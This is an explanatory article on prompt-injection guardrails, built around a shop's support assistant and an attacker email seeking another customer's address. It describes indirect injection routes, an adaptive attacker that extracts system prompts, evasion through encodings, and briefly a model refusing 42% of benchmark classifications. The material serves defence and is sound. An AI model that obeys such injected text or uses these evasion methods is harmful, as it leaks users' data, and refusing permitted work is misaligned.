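# Prompt injection guardrails and output sanitisation in products built on language models

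## What is prompt injection, and where can a product check for it?

Prompt injection is text that makes a large language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the developer or user. The problem arises when a product gives the model text from people the developer has no reason to trust, as many customer support, email, search and programming products now do. Developers usually add checks to these products. Some run before the model reads any text and others run after it has written its answer, and the two kinds catch quite different problems.

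A shop's support staff might use an assistant built on a language model. An employee types a request into a browser page, and the assistant reads the customer's emails, looks up the order record, writes a reply and shows it on the same page. It can also propose actions, such as a refund. The developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before the user's text, requires the assistant to be polite, discuss only this customer's orders and promise no refund above a certain sum.

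The developer sees the system prompt, the employee's request, the emails and the order record as four separate things, but the model receives them as one sequence. Software splits all the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and joins them end to end. The model calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next, then repeats this for each token after that. A rule in the system prompt works because it shifts those probabilities, and a sentence in a customer's email shifts them in the same way.

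Developers use tags to label each stretch of text as coming from the system, the user or an outside tool. Training teaches models to give some labels more authority than others, but nothing forces them to do so. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from the style of the text, and tend to rely on style over the tag when the two conflict.

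### Who attacks whom

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies these attacks by the attacker's relationship to the product. In direct injection, the attacker is the person using the product. If the shop opened its assistant to the public through a chat box, a customer could attack the shop by typing instructions meant to override the system prompt, perhaps to make the assistant reveal its confidential instructions or offer a discount that doesn't exist.

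An attacker doesn't need access to the product to carry out an indirect injection. For example, a stranger emails the support address, an employee with no bad intent asks the assistant to deal with the email, and the model receives the stranger's instructions with the rest of its input. NIST points out that the person harmed by indirect injection is often the user.

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce content its developer forbids. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. The techniques overlap, and an attacker can plant a jailbreak inside a document as easily as type one. The distinction matters for defence because a moderator would recognise the content a jailbreak is meant to produce as forbidden, whereas an instruction to copy another customer's address into a reply may contain no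 objectionable word and be an attack only because of who wrote it and what the assistant can access.

The first prompt injection attacks were by users against products, and attacks by strangers against users came later. The company Preamble privately reported the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 model on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), and made its warning public on 22 September. By then, Riley Goodside had already posted examples, on 11 September, in which instructions inside a passage submitted to GPT-3 for translation overrode the task. A day after Goodside's post, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" (a tweet had used the phrase that May) and argued that this was a security hole, because companies were already selling products that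 pasted customers' text into a prompt. Within days, Twitter users were hijacking a recruitment company's bot for fun.

In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro (*Ignore Previous Prompt*) studied direct injection attacks on GPT-3 that aimed to hijack the task or leak the prompt. They found that an attacker with little skill could do either with simple handwritten inputs.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, then introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks by someone outside the conversation. They demonstrated one on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which read a web page and followed instructions that were invisible to the person viewing it. They also listed email as a delivery route, and noted that some products at the time filtered what users typed but not retrieved text.

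Attackers have since used prompt injection in phishing emails. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign in which each email contained a conventional lure for the human recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant summarising the inbox. Those instructions could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent. Among other real cases, Barracuda described a bogus maintenance request designed to make a support bot reveal its configuration. Barracuda gave no figure for how widespread the campaign was, so the report shows that such emails are circulating but not how often they arrive or succeed.

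### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and the attack works on programs that build a query by inserting a visitor's text into the middle of a command. If the text contains characters that end the data field early, the database treats whatever follows as a command. NIST likens the flaw behind prompt injection to this older one. In both, data and instructions travel through the same channel.

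Databases guard against injection with parameterised queries, also called prepared statements. The program fixes the command in advance, with a placeholder for the data, and sends the data separately. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that the data cannot then alter the query. In 2022 Willison hoped for the same separation in language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. Niel Thiart pointed out to him that one GPT-3 model already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, but that model was still open to injection through the input. By April 2023 Willison thought the separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve on the current architecture.

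In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that it is quite possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can mitigate SQL injection. A database engine carries out instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries can keep the two apart because the engine already treats them differently. A language model has no such distinction; in his words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to favour the developer's instructions, and marking which text is data are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

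The shop's assistant also has to interpret a customer's message to be useful, whereas a database can store the message without interpreting it. Honest customers' emails are full of requests, such as to cancel an order, send a parcel to their office or refund an item, so the shop can't simply tell the model to ignore anything in an email that looks like an instruction. The shop has to separate requests that a customer is entitled to make from those that nobody outside the shop should be making, and the two can look alike.

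"May never" is a judgement about present designs, not a proof, and researchers are trying to build the missing boundary. Red Hat describes one method in which the application decides which tokens are data, and a fixed rotation of their numerical representations marks them as data for the model. Another method trains models to rank instructions by source. Red Hat puts its best test result at about 95% and its worst at 72%, and considers neither method complete. Even at 95%, one attempt in twenty gets through, and an attacker can easily send twenty emails.

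David C prefers a different idea from older security work, the "confused deputy", which is a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into acting on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is inherently confusable, so it is sensible to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit the consequences. For the shop, that means looking at every point between the employee's keyboard and screen, including those after the model has gone wrong.

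### One request, five places for a check

A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. An employee opens the case and asks the assistant to handle it. The shop could put a check at any of five points along the way.

1. User text. The employee's request reaches the shop's server. In a tool for staff only, this is probably the least suspicious text in the whole exchange. Behind a public chat box it would be the main way in for direct injection and jailbreaks.
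2. Retrieved text. The software fetches the customer's email and her order record. A check here can examine a stranger's words before the model reads them. The order record needs examining as well, because customers write parts of it, such as delivery notes and gift messages.
3. Generated text. The model drafts a reply. A check can now look for things that should not be in it, such as another customer's address, without knowing how they got there.
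4. Proposed tool calls. The model outputs a request to refund £40 to a particular card. Ordinary code decides whether to carry it out, and can apply a deterministic check, meaning a fixed rule that gives the same result for the same text: is the sum within the order total, and did this card pay for the order?
5. The sink. This is the program that receives the model's output, here the employee's browser. Browsers treat certain characters as page markup or code, so the shop has to encode the reply in such a way that the browser displays those characters and does nothing else with them. A database or a command shell would need different treatment.

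David C recommends that designers concentrate on the fourth point, using safeguards outside the model to constrain what the system can do. He cites a rule of thumb, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. While reading the kettle email, the assistant should therefore be able to do only what the customer could do herself.

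The path is often a loop. NIST describes agents, which are systems that run a model repeatedly, act on its output and feed the results back in. If the payment system replies to the refund request with a message, that message is added to the model's input, and the product has to run its check on retrieved text again.

Commercial toolkits divide the path similarly. *Guardrail Types*, in NVIDIA's documentation for its NeMo Guardrails library, lists checks on input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool execution and output. NVIDIA says input and output checks are the most common. That is a little worrying for a product like the shop's, which is exposed mainly through the emails it retrieves and the refunds it can issue.

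### Three jobs under one name

People call nearly all of these checks "guardrails", but they do three different jobs. Input guardrails detect attacks by examining text before the model reads it. Moderation judges content against rules, either before the product calls the main model (pre-flight moderation) or before it delivers the model's answer (post-generation moderation). Output sanitisation encodes, validates or removes parts of the output so that the output can't make the sink do something unsafe.

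Three messages to the shop show how little these jobs overlap. The first is a polite email asking the assistant to include the previous customer's phone number in its reply. It is an attack, but a content moderator would see nothing wrong with it. The second is a page of abuse about the kettle from a furious customer, which may well break the shop's content rules but isn't an attempt to redirect the model. In the third, a customer asks in good faith how to put a snippet of web code on her own site to show the shop's logo. Her email and the correct answer are both harmless, but if the shop's page inserts the answer without encoding it, the employee's browser may run the snippet instead of displaying it. Even a very good moderation service would not address the first or third message.

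### What the percentages count

Vendors and researchers report results for these checks as percentages that measure different things. Many input guardrails rely on a detector, a model that scores text for how likely it is to contain an attack. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags. If the shop tests its detector on 50 emails that contain injections and it flags 45, recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, so 10 flags among 500 ordinary emails make 2%. The team can raise recall by lowering the threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input, but this also raises the false-positive rate and interrupts more honest customers.

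Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker reaches the goal, so it measures the whole product. Suppose all 50 test emails try to extract a refund. The detector misses 5, the model ignores one of those, and the rule on refunds blocks two more, so 2 refunds go out and the rate is 4%. A product with a mediocre detector can therefore have a low attack success rate if the later checks are strong. High recall gives less protection than it seems to when there are no checks after the detector.

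The reported leak rate also depends on whether it counts individual attacks or rounds of attacks. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, sent attacks in rounds of ten and charted the share of rounds with a leak. If one attack in every round succeeds, the rate is 10% by attack and 100% by round.

The source of the attacks matters more than any of this. Most evaluations use a fixed set of known injections, which doesn't change in response to the defence. A fixed set takes few resources to run, and it lets a team compare two products or notice that an update has made things worse. Real attackers, however, can try attacks that aren't in the set. An adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defence responds. Deep and colleagues automated one using a language model that tried to extract secrets from a system prompt,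 kept its most successful attempts and rewrote them for the next round. After 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, five of the defences they tested had allowed only partial leaks. By round 277, all five had allowed near-total leaks, which an evaluation that stopped at round 25 would have missed.

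## How does an input guardrail decide what to block?

An input guardrail runs one or more checks on a text and passes the results to the product's code, which decides whether the text goes on to the model. A team that uses several checks will usually want to run the ones that need the least compute first, since text that fails a length limit needs no further analysis. A full sequence starts by applying limits on length and format, cleaning up the text and checking it against a set of pattern rules. It then runs a small trained classifier and a second language model that acts as a judge.

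Suppose an attacker posing as a customer emails the shop. They complain about a broken kettle, ask for a refund and quote a long earlier correspondence. In a polite paragraph near the end, they ask for the reply to include the delivery address from the previous customer's case, without mentioning rules or instructions. The email is about 2,000 tokens long, and the scores below are invented.

### Which text gets checked

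If an employee asks an assistant to deal with an email, a filter on the chat box would check the employee's request but not the email. However accurate the filter was, it could not catch an indirect injection in the email, so a team choosing a guardrail should find out early at what stage of processing it runs.

Azure Prompt Shields, part of Microsoft's Foundry platform, has two detectors. One scans what the user types for attacks by the user. The other looks for instructions hidden in documents, emails and web pages, and can scan both user input and tool responses. The shop's email would arrive as a tool response. Developers choose which points to scan, and if a shield misses attacks, Microsoft advises checking that those points match where the attacks come in.

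Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes Model Armor as checking prompts and answers, and extracting text from PDFs, spreadsheets and Word files. The shop's code would still have to submit the email for screening.

The prompt-attack filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails concentrates on what users type. *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, explains that a user's attack can closely resemble the developer's own system prompt, since both tell the model what it is and how to behave. Developers therefore put tags around the text they want checked. If they leave the tags out when calling a model through the InvokeModel operation, the service doesn't filter for prompt attacks, so a developer could switch the filter on, see no errors and still have no protection from it.

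AWS has since added ways to check the traffic between a model and its tools. Its *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes three checkpoints: before the model receives incoming messages, before a tool runs, and after the tool returns its result. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a service that runs individual checks at any step of an agent's work. A day later, its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks at the gateway between agents and their tools, outside the agent's code.

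The developer still has to pick the right check for each point. The sample code in AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* tests user input for prompt injection, but tests tool output only for violence, hate and personal data. A company that copied the sample unchanged would check its own employees' input for injections, but not emails from strangers that a tool retrieves.

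OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check in OpenAI Guardrails that examines only tool traffic, meaning the calls the model proposes and the data that tools return. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes Prompt Guard 2, a small model that developers can download and run on any text at any point in a product.

| Product | Does it inspect retrieved content? | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
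| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | Yes, if the developer passes it in | "Benign" or "malicious", from a score |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Yes, with the document shield on for tool responses | "Detected" and "filtered", each true or false |
| Model Armor (Google Cloud) | Yes, if the developer submits it | Match, no match or skipped |
| Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Only where the developer tags it or adds a check on tools | A block or a detection; the newer service returns a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 |
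| OpenAI Guardrails (OpenAI) | Yes, as tool output | A flag, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a short description |

### Limits, clean-up and pattern rules

A length or format limit is a few lines of ordinary code that checks only the size and type of the input and returns a yes or no almost instantly. It keeps out oversized files and protects the later checks, which have their own limits. Google Cloud caps Model Armor's injection filter at 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters. If a longer text produces no match, the service returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found", and it doesn't scan files above 4 megabytes. Code that blocks only on a match would therefore treat an unexamined document as clean. The shop should treat a skipped check as a flag, or split the document and submit the parts. The kettle email is well within the limit, and length doesn't indicate intent.

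Normalisation converts the text into a standard form for the later checks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) lists encodings and look-alike characters among the disguises that attackers use. Code can replace the look-alikes, delete invisible characters and decode common encodings with negligible computation. This step only cleans the text and does not decide whether to block it. Meta builds a little normalisation into Prompt Guard 2, which splits text into tokens in a way that resists attempts to break up words with extra spaces. Google Cloud's Model Armor does not inspect text in Base64 (a way of writing any data in plain letters and digits) or similar encodings, so customers have to decode it themselves.

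A decoder undoes only the encodings its author thought of. The model should also receive the cleaned text, because otherwise it reads something other than what the guardrail approved.

Pattern rules then search for known attack wording. Developers usually write them as regular expressions, formulas that match a family of similar strings. A rule returns a match or nothing, runs very fast and costs nothing per request. Munirathinam tested the rules in his own open-source tool, prompt-shield, with its more elaborate detectors switched off, on 8,276 attacks from three benchmarks that he had not used to design it. The rules caught about 92% of attacks that explicitly told the model to override its instructions and about 99% of attempts to send data out. They caught only 35% to 45% of the subtler indirect injections, which contained no override wording.

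The 99% is less reassuring than it may look for the kettle email, which is an attempt to get data out. An exfiltration attack usually has to name both the data and a destination, which a rule can match. This email needs no destination because the reply goes to the attacker anyway, so the shop's rules don't match it.

Some tools match more loosely, comparing the text with a store of past attacks and flagging close resemblances, though Munirathinam points out that this can't catch an attack unlike anything in the store. He also adapted a method from genetics, which lines up two sequences and scores partial matches, to count synonyms as near matches. On one public test set, it caught many attacks that the exact rules had missed, but it raised the false-positive rate from 0.9% to 3.8% on 339 harmless prompts that contained suspicious vocabulary.

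### A small trained classifier

A classifier learns from examples, so nobody has to write down what an attack looks like. The developer collects thousands of texts and labels each one benign or malicious. For each text the network produces two numbers, b for benign and m for malicious, and a standard formula turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e^m / (e^m + e^b)

Training compares the network's score for each text with the label and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a real attack a score of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6. If the score is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this across the whole collection many times. Texts that resemble the labelled attacks end up with high scores, including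 many that share no exact phrase with them.

Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on public collections of harmless web text, ordinary prompts and known attacks. Meta also added synthetic injections and material from attempts to defeat the earlier version. The larger of the two Prompt Guard 2 models has 86 million parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than the assistants it protects.

Meta also changed the penalty to discourage the network from fitting its benign training examples too closely. Meta penalises large negative energy on those examples. Energy is −log(e^m + e^b), which becomes very negative when the network produces a very large number for either label. Meta credits the change with better results on text unlike the training data.

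Those results show why a classifier's threshold matters. On Meta's private test of jailbreaks in English, the old version had an AUC of 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 21.2% of attacks. The new version caught 97.5% at the same false-positive rate, although its AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.998. A small number of harmless texts with very high scores can push the threshold above the scores of most attacks while barely lowering the AUC. The test covered direct jailbreaks, so neither recall figure is an estimate of how many injected emails the shop would catch.

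To set its own threshold, the shop could run 1,000 ordinary customer emails through the classifier and sort the scores. If it can tolerate a false-positive rate of 1%, it puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. It then runs known attacks through the classifier to measure recall at that threshold. Using the shop's own mail helps because, as Meta warns, results depend on the application, and further training on an application's own examples improves them.

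Scores from different products don't mean the same thing. AWS says its prompt-attack score measures severity, not certainty, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of an attack. Google Cloud instead offers three levels: "high", "medium and above" and "low and above". It suggests starting the injection filter at "medium and above", or at "high" for its Gemini Enterprise product to avoid false alarms.

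A guardrail can apply different thresholds to different senders. Munirathinam built a tracker that becomes stricter towards a source that repeatedly sends messages scoring just under the threshold. In his test, after ten such messages, the tool blocked a later message from the same source whose score would normally have been too low to block.

#### Long documents

Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, about a quarter of the kettle email. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning them in parallel. With a 64-token overlap between neighbouring segments, which makes an instruction less likely to be cut in two, the email splits into five segments. Their scores, invented for this example, are 0.02, 0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.31. The last segment contains the paragraph about the address.

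The shop then takes the highest of the five scores, which fits Meta's aim of detecting a violation anywhere in the text. An average would be a poor choice because even if the last segment had scored 0.98, the average would be only 0.21. The highest score here is 0.31, below the shop's threshold of 0.5, so the email passes.

Using the highest score causes more false alarms on long documents. If each harmless segment has a 1% chance of being flagged, and the chances are independent, a harmless document of n segments has a 1 − 0.99^n chance of being flagged. That is about 5% for five segments and 72% for 128 segments, which would cover Model Armor's maximum length. The real increase is probably smaller because segments of one document tend to resemble each other, but a shop that handles long attachments should still set its threshold using whole documents.

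#### What the classifier misses

Prompt Guard 2 let the kettle email through mainly because of how Meta defines a malicious prompt; the threshold had little to do with it. Meta counts only prompts that explicitly attempt to override earlier instructions, so a polite request for someone else's address falls outside the definition. The previous version also had a label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful". Microsoft defines document attacks more widely and includes commands to obtain data or commit fraud, so its shield is at least meant to catch emails like this one.

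Prompt Guard 2 is narrow in scope, but it is fast and cheap. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Meta measured 92 milliseconds for a full segment, and 19 milliseconds with a smaller version that has 22 million parameters. *Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a page from the hosting company Groq, lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens. At that price, the shop could scan 10,000 emails of this length for about a dollar.

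### A language model as judge

The last stage gives the text to a second language model, the judge, with instructions on how to assess it. The judge can use information that a classifier like Prompt Guard 2 never receives, such as what the employee asked for and what this customer is entitled to. Databricks, which offers such guardrails, says the judge can use context to tell a real violation from a news report or fiction. The shop would need this ability if a customer forwarded an article about prompt injection.

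In OpenAI's injection check, a judge assesses whether a proposed tool call, or the data a tool has returned, fits the user's goal. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the model proposes a weather lookup and a money transfer. The transfer triggers the guardrail because it has nothing to do with the weather. The judge returns a description of the action and a confidence score that the action doesn't fit the user's goal, and OpenAI's sample settings flag the action when that score reaches 0.7.

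OpenAI's check would help the shop if the kettle email caused the assistant to look up another customer's record. It would probably help less against an inflated refund, because it does not flag related actions that help accomplish the user's goal, and the employee asked for a refund. The rule that compares the refund with the order total is the better defence there.

Some attacks build up over several messages. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a separate judge that checks the recent conversation for such attacks, covering ten turns by default. Model Armor instead assesses each prompt and each answer on its own.

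Judges are slow. OpenAI measured a median of 1.5 seconds per check with its default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 5.9 seconds with GPT-5 nano. At the default model's speed, checking each of an agent's twenty tool calls would add half a minute. A judge also costs more to run than a small classifier because it has to process its own instructions as well as the whole text. If the product only generates text and changes nothing, it can run the check at the same time as the main model and hold back the answer until the result arrives. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) recommends this for its own detector.

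Their results also show how much depends on the choice of judge. They gave three small models the same instructions and 5,000 injected emails from a public competition. Google's Gemma flagged 96% of them, Meta's Llama 60% and Microsoft's Phi 17%. The models that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms. Of 330 harmless prompts that contained suspicious words, Gemma flagged about 42%, Llama 9% and Phi 1%. They had adjusted the wording of the instructions using Gemma, which may have put the other two at a disadvantage.

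Wu and Maslowski then tried a more elaborate setup modelled on a court, in which one model argues that the text is an attack, another argues that it is harmless, and a third decides. This reduced false alarms for Gemma and Llama, but the share of injected emails caught fell from 96% to 74% with Gemma and from 60% to 15% with Llama. They suspect that a single judge often assumes its verdict before giving reasons, and that having to weigh both sides makes the court less likely to flag an attack.

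OpenAI's test results show the risk of choosing a judge for its speed. On a synthetic set of 1,000 agent conversations, the default model caught 98.6% of the bad cases with a false-positive rate of 1%. GPT-4.1 nano had the shortest median time of the models tested and an AUC of 0.94, but it caught none of the bad cases at the same false-positive rate. Red Hat says that a fast judge is weaker than the model it protects and may fail to understand something the main model can follow, while an equally capable judge makes every request slower and more expensive. The judge is also a language model reading the attacker's text, so an injection can target it too.

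For the kettle email, the shop's judge receives the employee's request, the email and an instruction to look for anything this customer has no right to ask for. It returns a confidence of 0.86 (an invented figure) and quotes the paragraph about the address. The score is above the shop's threshold of 0.7, so the guardrail flags the email for the first time.

### A hidden test task

DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025, tests how the text affects a model, whereas all the checks described so far examine the text itself.

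The method gives a detection model a small task with a known answer. The developer tells the model to repeat a secret random code and ignore the text that follows, then adds the email. If the model returns the code, the email has not disturbed the task and can go on to the assistant. If the model does something else instead, such as starting to draft a reply with an address in it, the guardrail flags the email. The detection model has no tools or customer data, so an attack that takes it over gains nothing.

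This kind of detector works best when injections easily distract the model from returning the code. An off-the-shelf model is not ideal because its developers have trained it to resist distraction, so Liu and colleagues trained one to be more vulnerable. Munirathinam describes the training as a game between attacker and defender. The attacker searches for injections that would work on the real assistant but still let the detection model return the code. The defender then adjusts the detection model so that those injections disrupt it, while it still returns the code when the text is harmless.

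DataSentinel needs no list of suspicious words, which makes it attractive for catching subtle injections like the one in the kettle email. Each check requires a call to a language model, so it is slower than a small classifier. It will miss any injection that doesn't disrupt the test task. It may also wrongly flag legitimate emails full of requests, since a model that is easy to distract may act on those requests too.

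### Marking text is not the same as checking it

Developers often use three other techniques alongside guardrails. Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends. Spotlighting changes the untrusted text itself so that all of it looks different from instructions. Repeated instructions restate the model's task, perhaps after the customer's email as well as before it.

None of these methods returns a score or stops anything. The email still reaches the assistant, and the protection works only if the assistant treats the marked text as data. Wu and Maslowski put them in separate categories from detection for this reason, and consider separation by delimiters still fairly vulnerable and prompting often worse. Ye and colleagues found that models tend to rely on a text's style over its tag, which suggests why a delimiter can fail. Because a delimiter flags nothing, a team can't measure its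 recall and can only compare the attack success rate with and without it.

Microsoft includes spotlighting in Prompt Shields as a preview feature and leaves it off by default. The service converts documents into Base64, and the model decodes them. The encoded text uses more tokens, so it costs more and can push a large document over the input limit. Responses also occasionally mention the encoding to users who didn't ask about it. If the shop combined spotlighting with a scanner that does not decode Base64, such as Model Armor, it would have to scan each email before encoding it.

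### What to do with a flag

A guardrail's flag has no effect until the product's code acts on it, and the obvious action is to block the request. Model Armor's "inspect and block" setting returns a verdict to block, but the developer's application has to enforce it and show the user a message. Blocking suits a public chat box, where the person who loses the answer is usually the one who typed the attack. With indirect injection, blocking penalises a user who did nothing wrong. For example, an employee who asks for a summary of forty emails could lose the whole summary because one email contains an attack.

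The product could instead remove the suspicious passage and continue, if the check can locate it. Prompt Guard 2 narrows the location to a 512-token segment, and a judge can quote the sentence. AWS's tool checkpoints replace a tool's entire result with a notice that the guardrail blocked it. After cutting a passage, the shop should run the checks again on what remains, since an email can contain more than one injection.

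The assistant can also continue with fewer permissions. It could still read the kettle email and draft a reply, but for the rest of that case the shop's code would refuse to fetch other customers' records or issue refunds. This follows the rule David C cited, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. It is probably the best response to a middling score, because a false alarm means only a few extra clicks for the employee, and a real attack has few permissions to exploit. AWS now evaluates guardrail results in the same policy layer that controls which actions an agent may take, which seems a natural place for such a rule.

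The shop can also ask the employee whether to proceed. In its sample code for harmful content, AWS blocks content scoring 0.8 or above, sends scores from 0.4 up to 0.8 to human review and logs the rest. AWS says a financial company might block at 0.4. The employee should see the original passage rather than the assistant's summary, which the injection may have affected. Many people would click "continue" on a vague security warning, especially if they had already seen several that day, but few would approve sending a stranger's address to a customer if they saw the full request.

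The mildest response is to log the flag and let the input through. Google Cloud recommends starting with "inspect only", so that a team can see how often the filter would have blocked real traffic before it blocks anything. This setting is useless unless the customer also turns on logging. Microsoft's equivalent, "annotate", can return "detected: true, filtered: false", which means that the guardrail detected an attack but still passed it to the model.

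A confidence of 0.86 is high enough for the shop to do more than log the kettle email. It removes the paragraph about the address, restricts the assistant to this customer's order and shows the employee what it cut. The refund request then goes through the same checks on the order and the card as any other.

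## How accurate are input guardrails, and how many harmless inputs do they block?

Most of the text that an input guardrail checks is harmless. The shop gets far more honest complaints about kettles than emails asking for someone else's address, so the false-positive rate matters to it at least as much as recall. The best detectors now catch about 98% of attacks on test pages that resemble their training data. Detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar text. One caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark but only 2% in another. If attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector raises many more false alarms than true ones.

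### A benchmark built from live websites

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on web pages. The team works at Purdue University and Perplexity, which makes a browser agent (an assistant that reads web pages and acts on them for the user). Their benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages, each with one page that contains an injection and a clean copy of the same page. In 32,187 pairs, the injection comes from a live site that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The other pairs come from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

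Each attacked page has a clean copy that differs only in lacking the injection, so a detector cannot score well by relying on other differences between the pages. If the attacked pages came from forums and the clean pages from news sites, a detector could score well by telling forums from news.

To find the injections, the team started with pages that the agent's own classifier had flagged or that matched one of 25 text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had 1,092,957 candidates. Three language models judged each page twice, and the team kept the 58,036 pages that received at least four of six votes for containing an instruction meant to redirect an agent. Another model rewrote the rest of each page to replace names, brands and contact details, but left the injection unchanged. Thousands more pages failed later checks.

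An injection that neither the classifier nor the patterns picked up could not become a candidate, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the attacks that are hardest to recognise. Recall may therefore be higher on the benchmark than on the web.

The team gave sixteen general-purpose models a set of detection instructions and ran them on 9,175 pairs held back for testing. The headline measure was F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

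F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. On the pages' HTML, GPT-6 Astra had the best F1 of the general models, at 91.55 out of 100, but it flagged 14.32% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4.03% of them, but it missed about a fifth of the attacks, which lowered its F1 to 86.50. BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector that the researchers trained themselves, beat both with an F1 of 98.29 and a false-positive rate of 1.35%. It has 0.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the general models, and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

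BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage, though, because the team trained it on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark, while the other models had only their instructions. Its score shows how well a small detector can do on pages much like those it was trained on, but not how it would handle the shop's customer emails.

Page format also affects accuracy. Converting the same pages to Markdown, a plainer text format, lowered BrowseSafe-Guard's F1 to 93.26 and raised its false-positive rate to 7.40%. GPT-6 Astra's results barely changed. GPT-OSS 20B, a weaker model, caught 74% of attacks using its best single format and 88% when a flag in any of three formats counted. Counting flags this way can raise the false-positive rate but not lower it.

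Refusals can also distort these scores. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of the attacked HTML pages and 18% of the clean ones. On the clean pages it did classify, its false-positive rate was 6.53%. If a product treats each refusal as a flag, the rate rises to 23.57%.

### Training on pairs

BrowseSafe-Guard's training also uses the pairs. The detector gives each page a raw score, f(x), which can be any number, with higher scores meaning that an attack is more likely. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean copy x⁻, training tries to reduce this penalty:

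L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ·Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, the same penalty used to train ordinary classifiers. The first part of the formula applies it to each of the two pages separately, which trains the detector to label each one correctly.

The last term compares the attacked page's score with its copy's score, and is small when the attacked page scores at least m higher. It uses softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows steadily when z is positive. The number λ sets the term's weight.

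Suppose m = 1 and the attacked page scores 2. If the clean copy scores 1.5, the Softplus term is ln(1 + e^0.5), or 0.97. If the clean copy scores −2, the term is ln(1 + e^−3), or 0.05. The penalty is smaller in the second case because the gap between the two scores is wider. Chen and colleagues set m at 0.5 and λ at 0.75 for their text detector, which would make the weighted penalties 0.52 and 0.02.

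If the detector has learned to treat long forum threads as suspicious, it scores both copies of a thread higher by about the same amount. These increases cancel out in the subtraction, so they don't reduce the last term, whereas responding to the injection does. The first part is still necessary because a detector in use sees one page at a time and has no clean copy for comparison. It is unclear how much of BrowseSafe-Guard's lead comes from the last term and how much from having so many relevant training examples.

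### What a flag is worth when attacks are rare

Half of the pages in the test contain an attack, a far higher proportion than in any real product. When attacks are rarer, a flagged page is much more likely to be harmless.

BrowseSafe-Guard detected about 98% of attacks in HTML and passed 98.65% of clean pages. The detection rate (recall) is calculated from the detector's 98.30% accuracy, which is the average of the two rates because half of the test pages were attacks.

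Suppose that one page in 1,000 contains an attack and the product reads a million pages. The detector flags about 980 of the 1,000 pages that contain attacks. It also flags 1.35% of the other 999,000, which is about 13,500 harmless pages. About 7% of the roughly 14,500 flagged pages therefore contain an attack.

The same arithmetic for the other detectors gives these approximate figures:

| Detector, on HTML | Attacked pages flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless pages flagged, of 999,000 | Share of flags that are right |
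|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 980 | 13,500 | 7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 970 | 8,300 | 10% |
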